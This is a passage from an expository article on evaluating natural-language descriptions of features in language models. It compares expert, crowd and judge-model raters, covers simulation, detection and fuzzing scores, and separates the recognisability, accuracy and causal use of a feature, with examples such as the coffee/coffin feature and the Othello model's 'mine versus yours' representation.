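If experts and lay people hold different concepts, the best people to rate a description are again its intended users, as the safety researchers were in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. But "expert" is too broad a category for choosing raters, because people in the same field can use a description for different things.

A feature in a hospital's model might be active when staff have ordered urgent tests for infection. A clinician might describe it as "suspected sepsis" and consider it sensible evidence, which fits the sepsis criteria in T-FIX, since they include early clinical actions. The patient might want to know which of her symptoms caused the alarm, and "suspected sepsis" doesn't identify them. An auditor would want the description to specify that the feature responds to what staff did, not to the patient's condition. A model that relies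 on it may be reproducing the doctors' suspicion, and could fail for patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. All three could accept "suspected sepsis" as true of the feature's top examples, but only the clinician would find it adequate.

The tree study gives a rough idea of how much the choice of raters could matter. The average ratings of any two professions correlated at 0.75 to 0.81, while those of experts and students correlated at 0.38. If ratings of feature descriptions followed the same pattern, replacing lay raters with any relevant experts would change the scores more than switching from one kind of expert to another. However, correlations between group averages hide disagreement between individuals, and the students didn't know many of the trees.

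Experience with a subject also doesn't guarantee that raters will make the right distinctions. The dog experts usually said "dog", so a researcher who needs people to identify breeds would do better to test them on breeds than to ask how many years they have spent with dogs. The same applies to doctors, since a surgeon and a sepsis specialist look for different things. When the intended users are lay people, the raters should be too. "Meets SIRS criteria" may be exact and familiar to hospital doctors, but it doesn't help a patient who has never heard of this checklist for inflammation.

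The main practical objection to using specialists is that they are scarce and expensive. Havaldar and colleagues reduced the cost by asking experts for criteria once and having a judge model produce the individual ratings. Researchers could do the same for feature descriptions, but someone would still have to check that the judge model applied the criteria as the experts intended.

### When experts disagree or miss something

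A more serious objection is that experts also disagree with each other, so relying on them still leaves open whose concepts to use. Havaldar and colleagues report that their experts reached consensus, but each task had only one or two specialists, so this was not a demanding test. They designed the criteria so that another expert can substitute different ones, and each user could in principle get a score based on the priorities of their own profession. This is better than averaging, which can produce a score that fits nobody's concept, as with the wolves. A feature may then have several scores, and a researcher who reports only one has to say whose criteria it uses.

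Written criteria can also differ from what experts do. The experts who reviewed the sepsis explanations said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than formal scoring rules. An explanation that follows the rules may score well but miss what an experienced doctor would notice at the bedside.

Better selection of raters also cannot correct a blind spot that a whole profession shares. In T-FIX, a claim that matches no criterion gets 0, whether it is irrelevant or a real discovery. In the cosmology task, models estimate two properties of the universe from maps of matter. According to Havaldar and colleagues, researchers don't yet know how to characterise these properties. The experts' criteria list features such as clusters and voids. If a model had found some other pattern in the maps that predicts the answer better, an explanation would lose points for describing it truthfully.

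People can sometimes learn a concept they were missing, as chess grandmasters have from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Until they do, they can't tell an unfamiliar pattern from a meaningless one when they rate it. Researchers can test such a pattern without human ratings by checking whether it predicts the right answer on new examples.

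## Language models as stand-in raters

Specialists are scarce, and even low-paid crowd workers would cost too much to rate every feature of a large model. *Beyond Top Activations* paid 0.4 cents per rating, and checking one description cost $2.16. At that price, checking descriptions for all 16 million features of the GPT-4 autoencoder would cost about $35 million. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, could check 100 text passages for each of 100,000 features for $588. At that rate, 16 million features would cost about $94,000. The first study used images and the second used text, so the costs aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to explain why judge models now do most of the rating.

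### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first large project of this kind was by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions by simulation:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description.
2. Given only the description, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word or piece of a word in a passage.
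3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

In this invented example, a feature responds to words for round shapes, and a judge model simulates it from two candidate descriptions.

| | The | round | table | has | a | circular | top | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "round shapes" | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.96 |
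| Predicted from "furniture" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.38 |

According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3% of the total) scored 0.8 or more, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

Simulation is expensive because the judge model must predict a number for every word. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $3,600 to $18,700 per 100,000 features. They proposed simpler tests that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier.

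In detection, the judge model receives the description and several passages, and selects those that should activate the feature. *C²R* includes a complete example with a description of round or circular shapes and 15 short passages. Nine passages have nothing to do with roundness, five use "circular" or "round" for a shape, and the last mentions the eleventh round of a sports competition. A judge model that relies on spelling rather than meaning would include that last passage.

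Fuzzing tests a description against individual words. The judge model is given a passage with some words marked and judges whether all of them fit the description. For the description "round shapes", the marked words fit in "The ROUND table has a CIRCULAR top" but not in "The round TABLE has A circular top".

The same description can score very differently under different scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues report that a description about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge model recognised such verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague to pick out the right passages. Another description, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which also requires predicting which part of the address activates the feature.

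The people who write a judge model's prompt also set some of its concept boundaries. Paulo and colleagues include worked examples in their prompts, including one for the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection prompt, the sample answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. In the fuzzing prompt, the sample answer accepts a passage with the "end" of "defensive end" marked. All of these are football positions but none is a tight end, so a strict reader would reject them all and a loose reader would accept them all. This one odd example probably has little effect on the scores.

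### How closely judge models match people

Several studies have compared judge models with human raters. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well a description fitted a passage. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used no descriptions. Their raters saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to find the one that did not. In *C²R*, people wrote their own descriptions and then did the detection task. *From Input to Output* and *Many Are My Names* (2026) also covered a feature's effects on a model's output.

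| Study | Items | Human raters | Agreement with the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 descriptions, 700 passages | Human evaluators | Correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection |
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 features | The two authors | Correlation of 0.85 |
| *C²R* | 30 features, 450 answers per person | Three people recruited at a university | 97.3% of answers; correlation of 0.74 between scores |
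| *From Input to Output* | 40 features | Two interpretability researchers | 38 and 37 of 40 pass-or-fail decisions |
| *Many Are My Names* | 25 features | One main annotator, one second annotator | 92% of answers |

The percentages look better than the correlations partly because many items are easy. In the *C²R* example, if a person and a judge model differed on the sports round, their answers would still match for 14 of the 15 passages. In *Many Are My Names*, the annotators read the judge model's note about an effect before deciding whether an output showed it. Their agreement shows that people can apply the judge model's concept, but they might have described the effect differently without the note.

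Paulo and Belrose, who call human evaluation the gold standard, give the most detailed comparison of human and model raters. Human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. The judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly scored features lower than the human did, which suggests that it wasn't finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's.

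The four larger judge models agreed more with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human (0.77 to 0.84). Noise is enough to explain this gap, because the human saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, while each model saw 100. With 15 sets and an accuracy of 65%, chance alone typically moves a feature's score by about 12 percentage points. The gap could also mean that language models share concepts that differ from people's.

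Agreement between judge models can't replace a comparison with people, since two models can make the same mistake. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. This shows that the ratings don't depend entirely on one model, but people might still rate differently.

### Validated against one crowd

A judge model that passes such a test has matched particular people on particular items. The raters in the table include a study's own authors, interpretability researchers and university recruits. None of the comparisons was designed to test the judge model against groups with different concepts.

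A judge model can agree closely with one panel while applying another panel's concept. Of the two invented panels that rated "offensive language", panel A counted friendly swearing as offensive and panel B counted mockery of religion. A judge model that copied panel A perfectly would still agree with panel B on 91% of the 1,000 comments, because both panels rate the 60 insults as offensive and the 850 harmless comments as not offensive. All 90 disagreements would be about the swearing and the mockery. Researchers who had only panel B's ratings might well accept 91% agreement and then score every feature with a judge that applies panel A's concept.

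Studies can also rely on an earlier validation of judge models. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge and cites Paulo and colleagues' finding that judge models' ratings correlate with people's. Paulo and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, and the correlation was 0.59 for detection, the score that *SAEBench* adapts. Their finding supports the general method but is weak evidence that GPT-4o mini's concept boundaries match people's.

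### Whose concepts a judge model holds

People hold several variants of even common concepts, so a judge model would ideally reflect that variety or at least make clear which variant it uses. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested whether language models can imitate this variety, using five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had received more alignment training, which adjusts a model's answers to fit preferences expressed by people or by another AI model.

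To simulate a population, the researchers asked each model the same questions many times, either increasing the randomness of its answers or putting text before the question. The text was a persona (race, gender, home town, age and occupation), an unrelated passage, or a passage with its words scrambled.

In the first task, each of 150 simulated people named the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", twice for each of 199 words. The diversity score compares how far apart one person's two colours are with how far apart different people's colours are:

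diversity = average over people of |own difference − difference between people| ÷ √2

If your own two choices differ by 10 units and different people's choices differ by 30, your contribution is 20 ÷ √2 ≈ 14.1. A score near zero means people differ from each other about as much as they differ from themselves, as they would if everyone held the same vague concept. Real people averaged 15.82, higher than any model.

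The second task used Marti and colleagues' similarity questions about animals and politicians, and the same kind of clustering model, to estimate the probability that a population held more than one version of a concept. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was very low for most language models, although a few non-aligned ones reached the human level. The models also mostly failed to show more variety for politicians than for animals.

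Alignment training reduced diversity by an average of 0.495 points in the colour task and 0.079 in the estimated probability, though the models based on Google's Gemma were a partial exception. The colour reduction is small compared with the human score of 15.82, so alignment training probably explains only a little of the models' lack of variety with colours.

Unrelated or scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did, so researchers who want a nurse's concept of "urgent" can't assume they will get it by telling a judge model to answer as a nurse. Murthy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models told to answer as members of a demographic group did not reproduce that group's answers to opinion surveys.

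These models were small and far weaker than current judge models, and Murthy and colleagues say larger ones may behave differently. They compared the models only with people in the United States or recruited by researchers there. The tasks also measure associations and similarity, which may reveal little about where someone draws a concept boundary. Still, the results are a reason not to treat ten answers from one judge model like answers from ten people. If three people in ten count wolves as dogs and the judge model doesn't, it may answer no in all ten runs.

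The study doesn't show whose concept the models use. It presumably reflects a mix of the usage in their training text, the preferences used in alignment training and the wording of the prompt, and it may not match any particular group's concept.

### When models write and approve the descriptions

Many researchers use language models both to write descriptions and to judge them. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses the same version of Gemini for both. The circularity is limited because the feature's real activations determine which of the judge model's answers are correct. A model therefore can't get a high detection score just by rating its own description favorably.

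A judge model can get a higher detection score because it reads a word in the same unusual way as the model that wrote the description. Suppose a model describes a feature that is active on insults and friendly swearing as "offensive language", and the judge also counts friendly swearing as offensive. The detection score will be perfect, but a reader who shares panel B's concept will expect the feature to respond to mockery of religion. The score shows only that the description works between models that use words the same way.

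A model can also rate its own descriptions too highly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. Their descriptions predicted activations with a precision of only 0.64, meaning that the neuron was inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted its description.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for finding such failures and tested it on 16,384 features from a Gemma 2 model. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every feature. Each description was scored on fuzzing, detection and similarity in meaning to the activating passages. Llama was the judge model for fuzzing and detection, including for its own descriptions.

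Three interpretability researchers used the tool to sort the features into five categories:

- well explained
- noisy, meaning that the activating passages have no coherent pattern
- arbitrarily split, meaning that two features divide one concept without a clear boundary
- missing a pattern in spelling or word form
- missing a pattern in topic or tone

Each of the three researchers labelled 138 to 168 features or feature pairs by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. In all three sets of results, 45% to 51% of the features were labelled well explained and most of the others noisy.

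Kim and colleagues compared these results with those from a version that used only automatic measures, on 233 features that one author had categorised with help from a language model. The automatic version identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers' results identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features but 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the automatic version.

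The comparison probably makes judge models look weaker than they are. The automatic version accepted any description with an average score above 0.35, although Kim and colleagues say random guessing would average 0.5. A stricter cut-off would presumably have passed fewer noisy features. The 233 reference answers also reflect one person's view of the categories. The three researchers agreed only moderately to substantially (kappa of 0.48 to 0.66), and differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "noisy".

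People who check a model's descriptions can also be influenced by them. One of the three researchers read the descriptions before the passages, and reversed three decisions after a closer look. The two who read the passages first didn't have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that order, which would also have made the test in *Many Are My Names* more demanding.

### The case for judge models

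Language models are cheap enough to make better measures possible, as well as more ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having crowd workers label every input would cost about $600 per description. Detection on the same number of text passages would cost about $3 at the price Paulo and colleagues give for Llama. A noisy or slightly biased label on every input may be more useful than careful human ratings of ten top examples.

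Judge models may also have more knowledge than crowd workers. Murthy and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT annotated text better than crowd workers. A judge model that can recognise a yellow warbler could score "yellow warbler" above "yellow bird" where lay raters could not. Judge models could plausibly have the same advantage with feature descriptions in medicine or law, but this needs testing in each field because a model can use a technical term fluently and still apply it wrongly.

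Consistency is a weaker argument for using language models as raters than it seems. Although a judge model doesn't get tired and the same one can rate every feature, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for individual features were unstable even with the judge model fixed. The paper measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a share near 0 means that the scores are mostly noise.

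| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the same description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The two figures in each cell are for a small and a larger language model. Average scores across all features changed little under most conditions, so the instability is easy to miss. For simulation and detection, the ten best features from two random samples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Human raters would face the same problem if they saw different examples, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. The fuzzing results are more worrying for judge models, because rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change its score much. Van der Ben and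 colleagues didn't test how much the scores would change with a different judge model.

The best argument for judge models may be that researchers can examine their concept boundaries in detail. A judge model can answer questions about 5,000 pictures of wolves, foxes and huskies, which no crowd worker would do, and researchers can publish the answers. They can also vary the definition in the model's prompt and measure how its answers change. If two groups disagree about "offensive language", researchers could write each group's definition, check the judge model against members of both groups on the disputed cases, and report two scores for each feature. They would still need human raters, but only for the few kinds of input on which people disagree.

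## Recognisable, accurate and used descriptions

Replacing one group of raters with another, or with a judge model, changes whose concept a score reflects. It doesn't settle what researchers can justifiably conclude from a good score, and they have used such scores to support at least three different claims.

A feature is recognisable if people who look at its strongest examples agree on what those examples have in common. A description is accurate if it predicts, over all inputs, when the feature is active. A feature is used as described if changing it, and nothing else, changes the model's behaviour in the way the description implies. For example, removing a feature described as "French" should make the model less likely to write French, and strengthening it should make the model more likely to.

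*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition of representation that requires accuracy and use, but not recognisability. To represent a concept, part of a model must respond to instances of the concept (accuracy), and changing that part must change the concept's role in the model's predictions (use).

None of the properties implies another. Each of these invented features has only one.

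| Description | Strongest examples | All inputs | Effect of changing the feature | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | Everyone sees French text | Also active on most Spanish and some English text | None | Recognisable |
| "an odd number of commas" | Nobody sees a pattern | Active exactly when the number is odd | None | Accurate |
| "politeness" | Nobody sees a pattern | Active on polite and rude text alike | Strengthening it makes replies more polite | Used |

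### Features of untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features can't be evidence of learning, however sensible they look. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test the scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of the same models. For the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input. For the third, they used the original weights from before training.

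They also wanted a control for which interpretation should fail, so they took the trained model and gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared. Two occurrences of "coffee", for example, had unrelated embeddings.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which checks whether they fit marked words. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. The scores therefore carry some information about learning in small models, but apparently much less in larger ones. The largest model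 tested had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features respond to more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low, because their features tended to respond to one token or a handful. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, though, since the control's was high throughout.

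One possible explanation is that language is already sparse, because any particular word is rare. If a list of activations x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small simulations that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

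"The word 'coffee'" may accurately describe a feature in a random network, but the feature can't be used as described, because the network's predictions are meaningless. Choosing better raters wouldn't reveal this, since people would presumably agree most easily on single-word features. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't establish that autoencoders find anything more in trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. They recommend routinely scoring a randomised version of the model as a baseline.

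### Good examples and poor predictions

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL are an early example of high scores without accuracy. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. A separate set of sentences contained text known to activate the neuron.

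The descriptions had a precision of 0.64, as reported earlier, and a recall of 0.50, so half of the text that activated a typical neuron fell outside its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". The average F1 was still 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Within this group, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), perhaps partly because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

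Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the top-and-random samples used in simulation, which seldom reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that a sample's five random passages include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, nothing in the sample contradicts the description.

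Some descriptions were too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover lasagne. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so the figures above cover only sentences that a description clearly did or did not fit.

Sparse autoencoders haven't removed the problem. Ronge and colleagues examined published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, using feature descriptions written by the language model o4-mini. A feature in one of the last layers is described as "references to coffee", but it is active on the fragment "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". So the model does use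 the feature, but the feature detects the letters "coff" rather than references to coffee. A feature described as "the word 'Morocco'" was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

An ordinary accuracy score could miss that a feature described as "coffee" is also active on coffins. Suppose that, of 10,000 passages, 95 mention coffee and 5 mention coffins, and the feature is active only on those 100. The description "coffee" then has a correlation of 0.97 with the feature. Coffins are too rare to lower the score much, so only someone who thought to test them would find the mistake.

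Other descriptions in the same collection are wrong, and computing a correlation would immediately show this. One feature is described as responding to "discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it is active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues also found good descriptions. A feature from a middle layer, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. They argue that for safety-critical uses even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern. That seems a fair warning, but they chose their cases by hand, so their results don't show how common such errors are or how far to trust a description picked at random.

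### Accurate about activity, wrong about effects

Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are equal on every natural input, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example and proves a general version of the point. Natural inputs show only how a model responds to the variation they contain. Two models could behave identically on all natural inputs and still respond in opposite ways to an edit that produces activations those inputs never produce. So without further assumptions about the model, a score based only on natural activations and outputs can't determine the size, or even the direction, of an intervention's effect.

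Guo and colleagues found the same gap in practice in four language models. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across eleven tasks, predictions based on how features varied with the output got the direction of a removal's effect right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91–97%. The 17–35% range somewhat exaggerates the first method's failure, because it predicts no effect for features that are inactive on the last token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong.

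Huang and colleagues had earlier tested the GPT-2 neurons by transplanting activations from one prompt into another. If certain neurons encode the year, then copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On tasks with numbers, verbs, times and places, neurons chosen by the scores of their descriptions did about as badly as neurons chosen at random, apart from a modest advantage for numbers. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words did much better, though hundreds had to be transplanted together. So a neuron's activity can help show how the model uses it, and part of the problem with GPT-4's descriptions was that they were inaccurate.

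The clearest example of a description that seems good but gets a feature's effect wrong comes from Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They describe two features that are active on the word "green", have similar strongest examples and directly promote words for green. Both are active when the model is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second has no effect on it. The second feature connects mainly to later features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that stand for colours on web pages, and suppressing it changes the model's hex code for green to the one for blue. "Green" reasonably describes when either feature is active and what the first one does, but it is too broad a description of what the second one does. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

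A larger study measured how consistent a feature's effects are. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. They did this in up to 64 contexts per feature and calculated the average similarity between the changes:

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of contexts i and k

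where Δᵢ is the list of changes in context i. C equals 1 if removing the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions.

Almost no features had one consistent direction of effect. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did, for three types of autoencoder. Among features that were reliably active during copying, rule-following and translation, 3 of 239 did. Yet removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%.

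Inconsistent effects don't always count against a description. A feature that helps to copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and "copies an earlier word" describes that well. The results for country features are harder to explain this way, because a description such as "France" suggests a stable effect. Between 14% and 36% of them had effects that varied along only a few directions, and the rest mostly had no clear pattern. Hoang and colleagues chose features by their role in the tasks and did not score any descriptions, so the study can't show how many accurate descriptions fail. It does show that a description of when a feature is active will seldom be enough to predict the effect of removing it.

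A description can also be used without being accurate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network that stored 22 known concepts in eight numbers. To save space, the network stored some concepts as opposites along a single direction. An autoencoder feature can point along that direction, but its activation can't be negative, so it is active for one concept of the pair and inactive for the other. Removing the feature when the second concept is present has no effect, because the feature is already inactive. But pushing the network's activations backwards along the same direction produces that concept. A researcher could therefore use the feature to steer the network towards the second concept, but not to monitor that concept.

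In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 concepts had a closely matching feature that never became active when the concept was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Bal also tested 83 concepts on GPT-2 and found a close match for seven, one of which failed in this way. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

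A feature that a model uses, and that has an accurate description, can still look meaningless to people who expect a different concept. The best-documented example is a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to name a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

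Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a model's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at its best layer. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

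Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newly trained probes.

| Concepts | Probe | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
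| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | – | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures are for the best layer. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the linear probe for black and white did no better than a prediction that used where players had placed discs and ignored every flip.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

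colour = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t gives this product in all four cases. If the model stores m along one direction, a linear probe can read "mine" directly, but reading "black" requires multiplying m by t (whose turn it is), which a nonlinear probe can do. A plausible reason to store m is that the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these directions. They pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the push. Late in a game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identified the full board, so it must have another way to find them. Even then, pushing the activations changed the predicted moves.

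Suppose such a feature is active whenever the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move. In 1,000 positions, half with black to move, the square holds a disc of the player about to move in 400, an opponent's disc in 400 and nothing in 200. The description "black disc" correlates with the feature at 0.17, and "disc of the player about to move" at 1.00. Raters who saw only pictures of the boards would find about as many white discs as black ones on that square and would probably conclude that the feature means nothing.

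"Black" and "white" were not quite false, since Li and colleagues had already used their nonlinear probes to change the model's moves, and in the later comparison that method left only slightly more errors (0.12). But the human vocabulary led them to a mistaken conclusion about how the model stores the board, and to a more complicated way of editing it. The better concept, "my pieces", is familiar to anyone who has played a board game, so the raters' concepts would have been adequate if someone had offered the right one.

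### Tests for each claim

The property a researcher claims determines which test is relevant.

| Claim | Suitable test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Several people describe the strongest examples separately, or predict new ones | The feature may respond to other things more weakly |
| Accurate | Correlation over all inputs, plus near misses such as "coffin" | The feature may have no effect, or a different one |
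| Used as described | Predict the effect, change the feature, and compare with changes to similar features | The change may act through an unusual route |
| Learned | Score a randomised version of the model too | The trained model may not use the feature |

Interventions also have problems. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a researcher who edits a feature and inserts the rebuilt activations changes the model through both the edit and the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. An edit can mislead even without reconstruction error. They describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was dormant in normal operation. An edit can also hide a feature's role, because a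 model with two routes to an answer may give the same answer after losing a feature that it normally uses.

Human concepts affect each of these tests differently. Recognisability depends entirely on the raters' concepts. Accuracy depends on them through the concept labels, which change if raters count wolves as dogs. Tests of use depend on them least when the predicted effect is a particular word, such as "red" in place of "green". But if the output is predicted to become more affectionate, someone has to decide what counts as affectionate.

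### When one property is enough

Many uses of a description don't require all three properties. A monitor that flags text about a topic needs a feature with an accurate description, whether or not the model uses that feature. Someone who wants to steer a model needs a reliable effect, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can remain useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong. Huang and colleagues, though critical, allow that GPT-4's descriptions can help researchers explore hypotheses, and Guo and colleagues say much the same of discovery scores.

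This reply is right as long as people rely only on the property they have tested. They go wrong when they treat evidence for one property as evidence for another. For instance, someone might suppress a feature labelled "references to coffee" because the examples looked convincing, and lose "coffin" as well.

Wrong guesses matter least in exploration, where they waste only the time needed to test them. Still, recognisable examples may not narrow the search much. Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so that random ranking would average 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when it saw only the strongest examples, and 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature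 promotes and the later features it connects to. For a group of five, a researcher who tested the features in the suggested order would reach the right one after about 2.8 tests with the examples alone and 2.4 with all the information, compared with 3 in a random order.

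## Concepts that people lack

The Othello model's features matched "my pieces", a concept every player already had. Other features may respond to something that people have no word for, would have to study before they could recognise, or perhaps could never grasp.

People can lack a word for something they understand well. Before anyone coined "doomscrolling", people needed a sentence to describe the habit. Similarly, a feature might respond to passages in which someone explains a joke to the person who told it. English has no word for this pattern, but readers would recognise it at once if somebody pointed it out.

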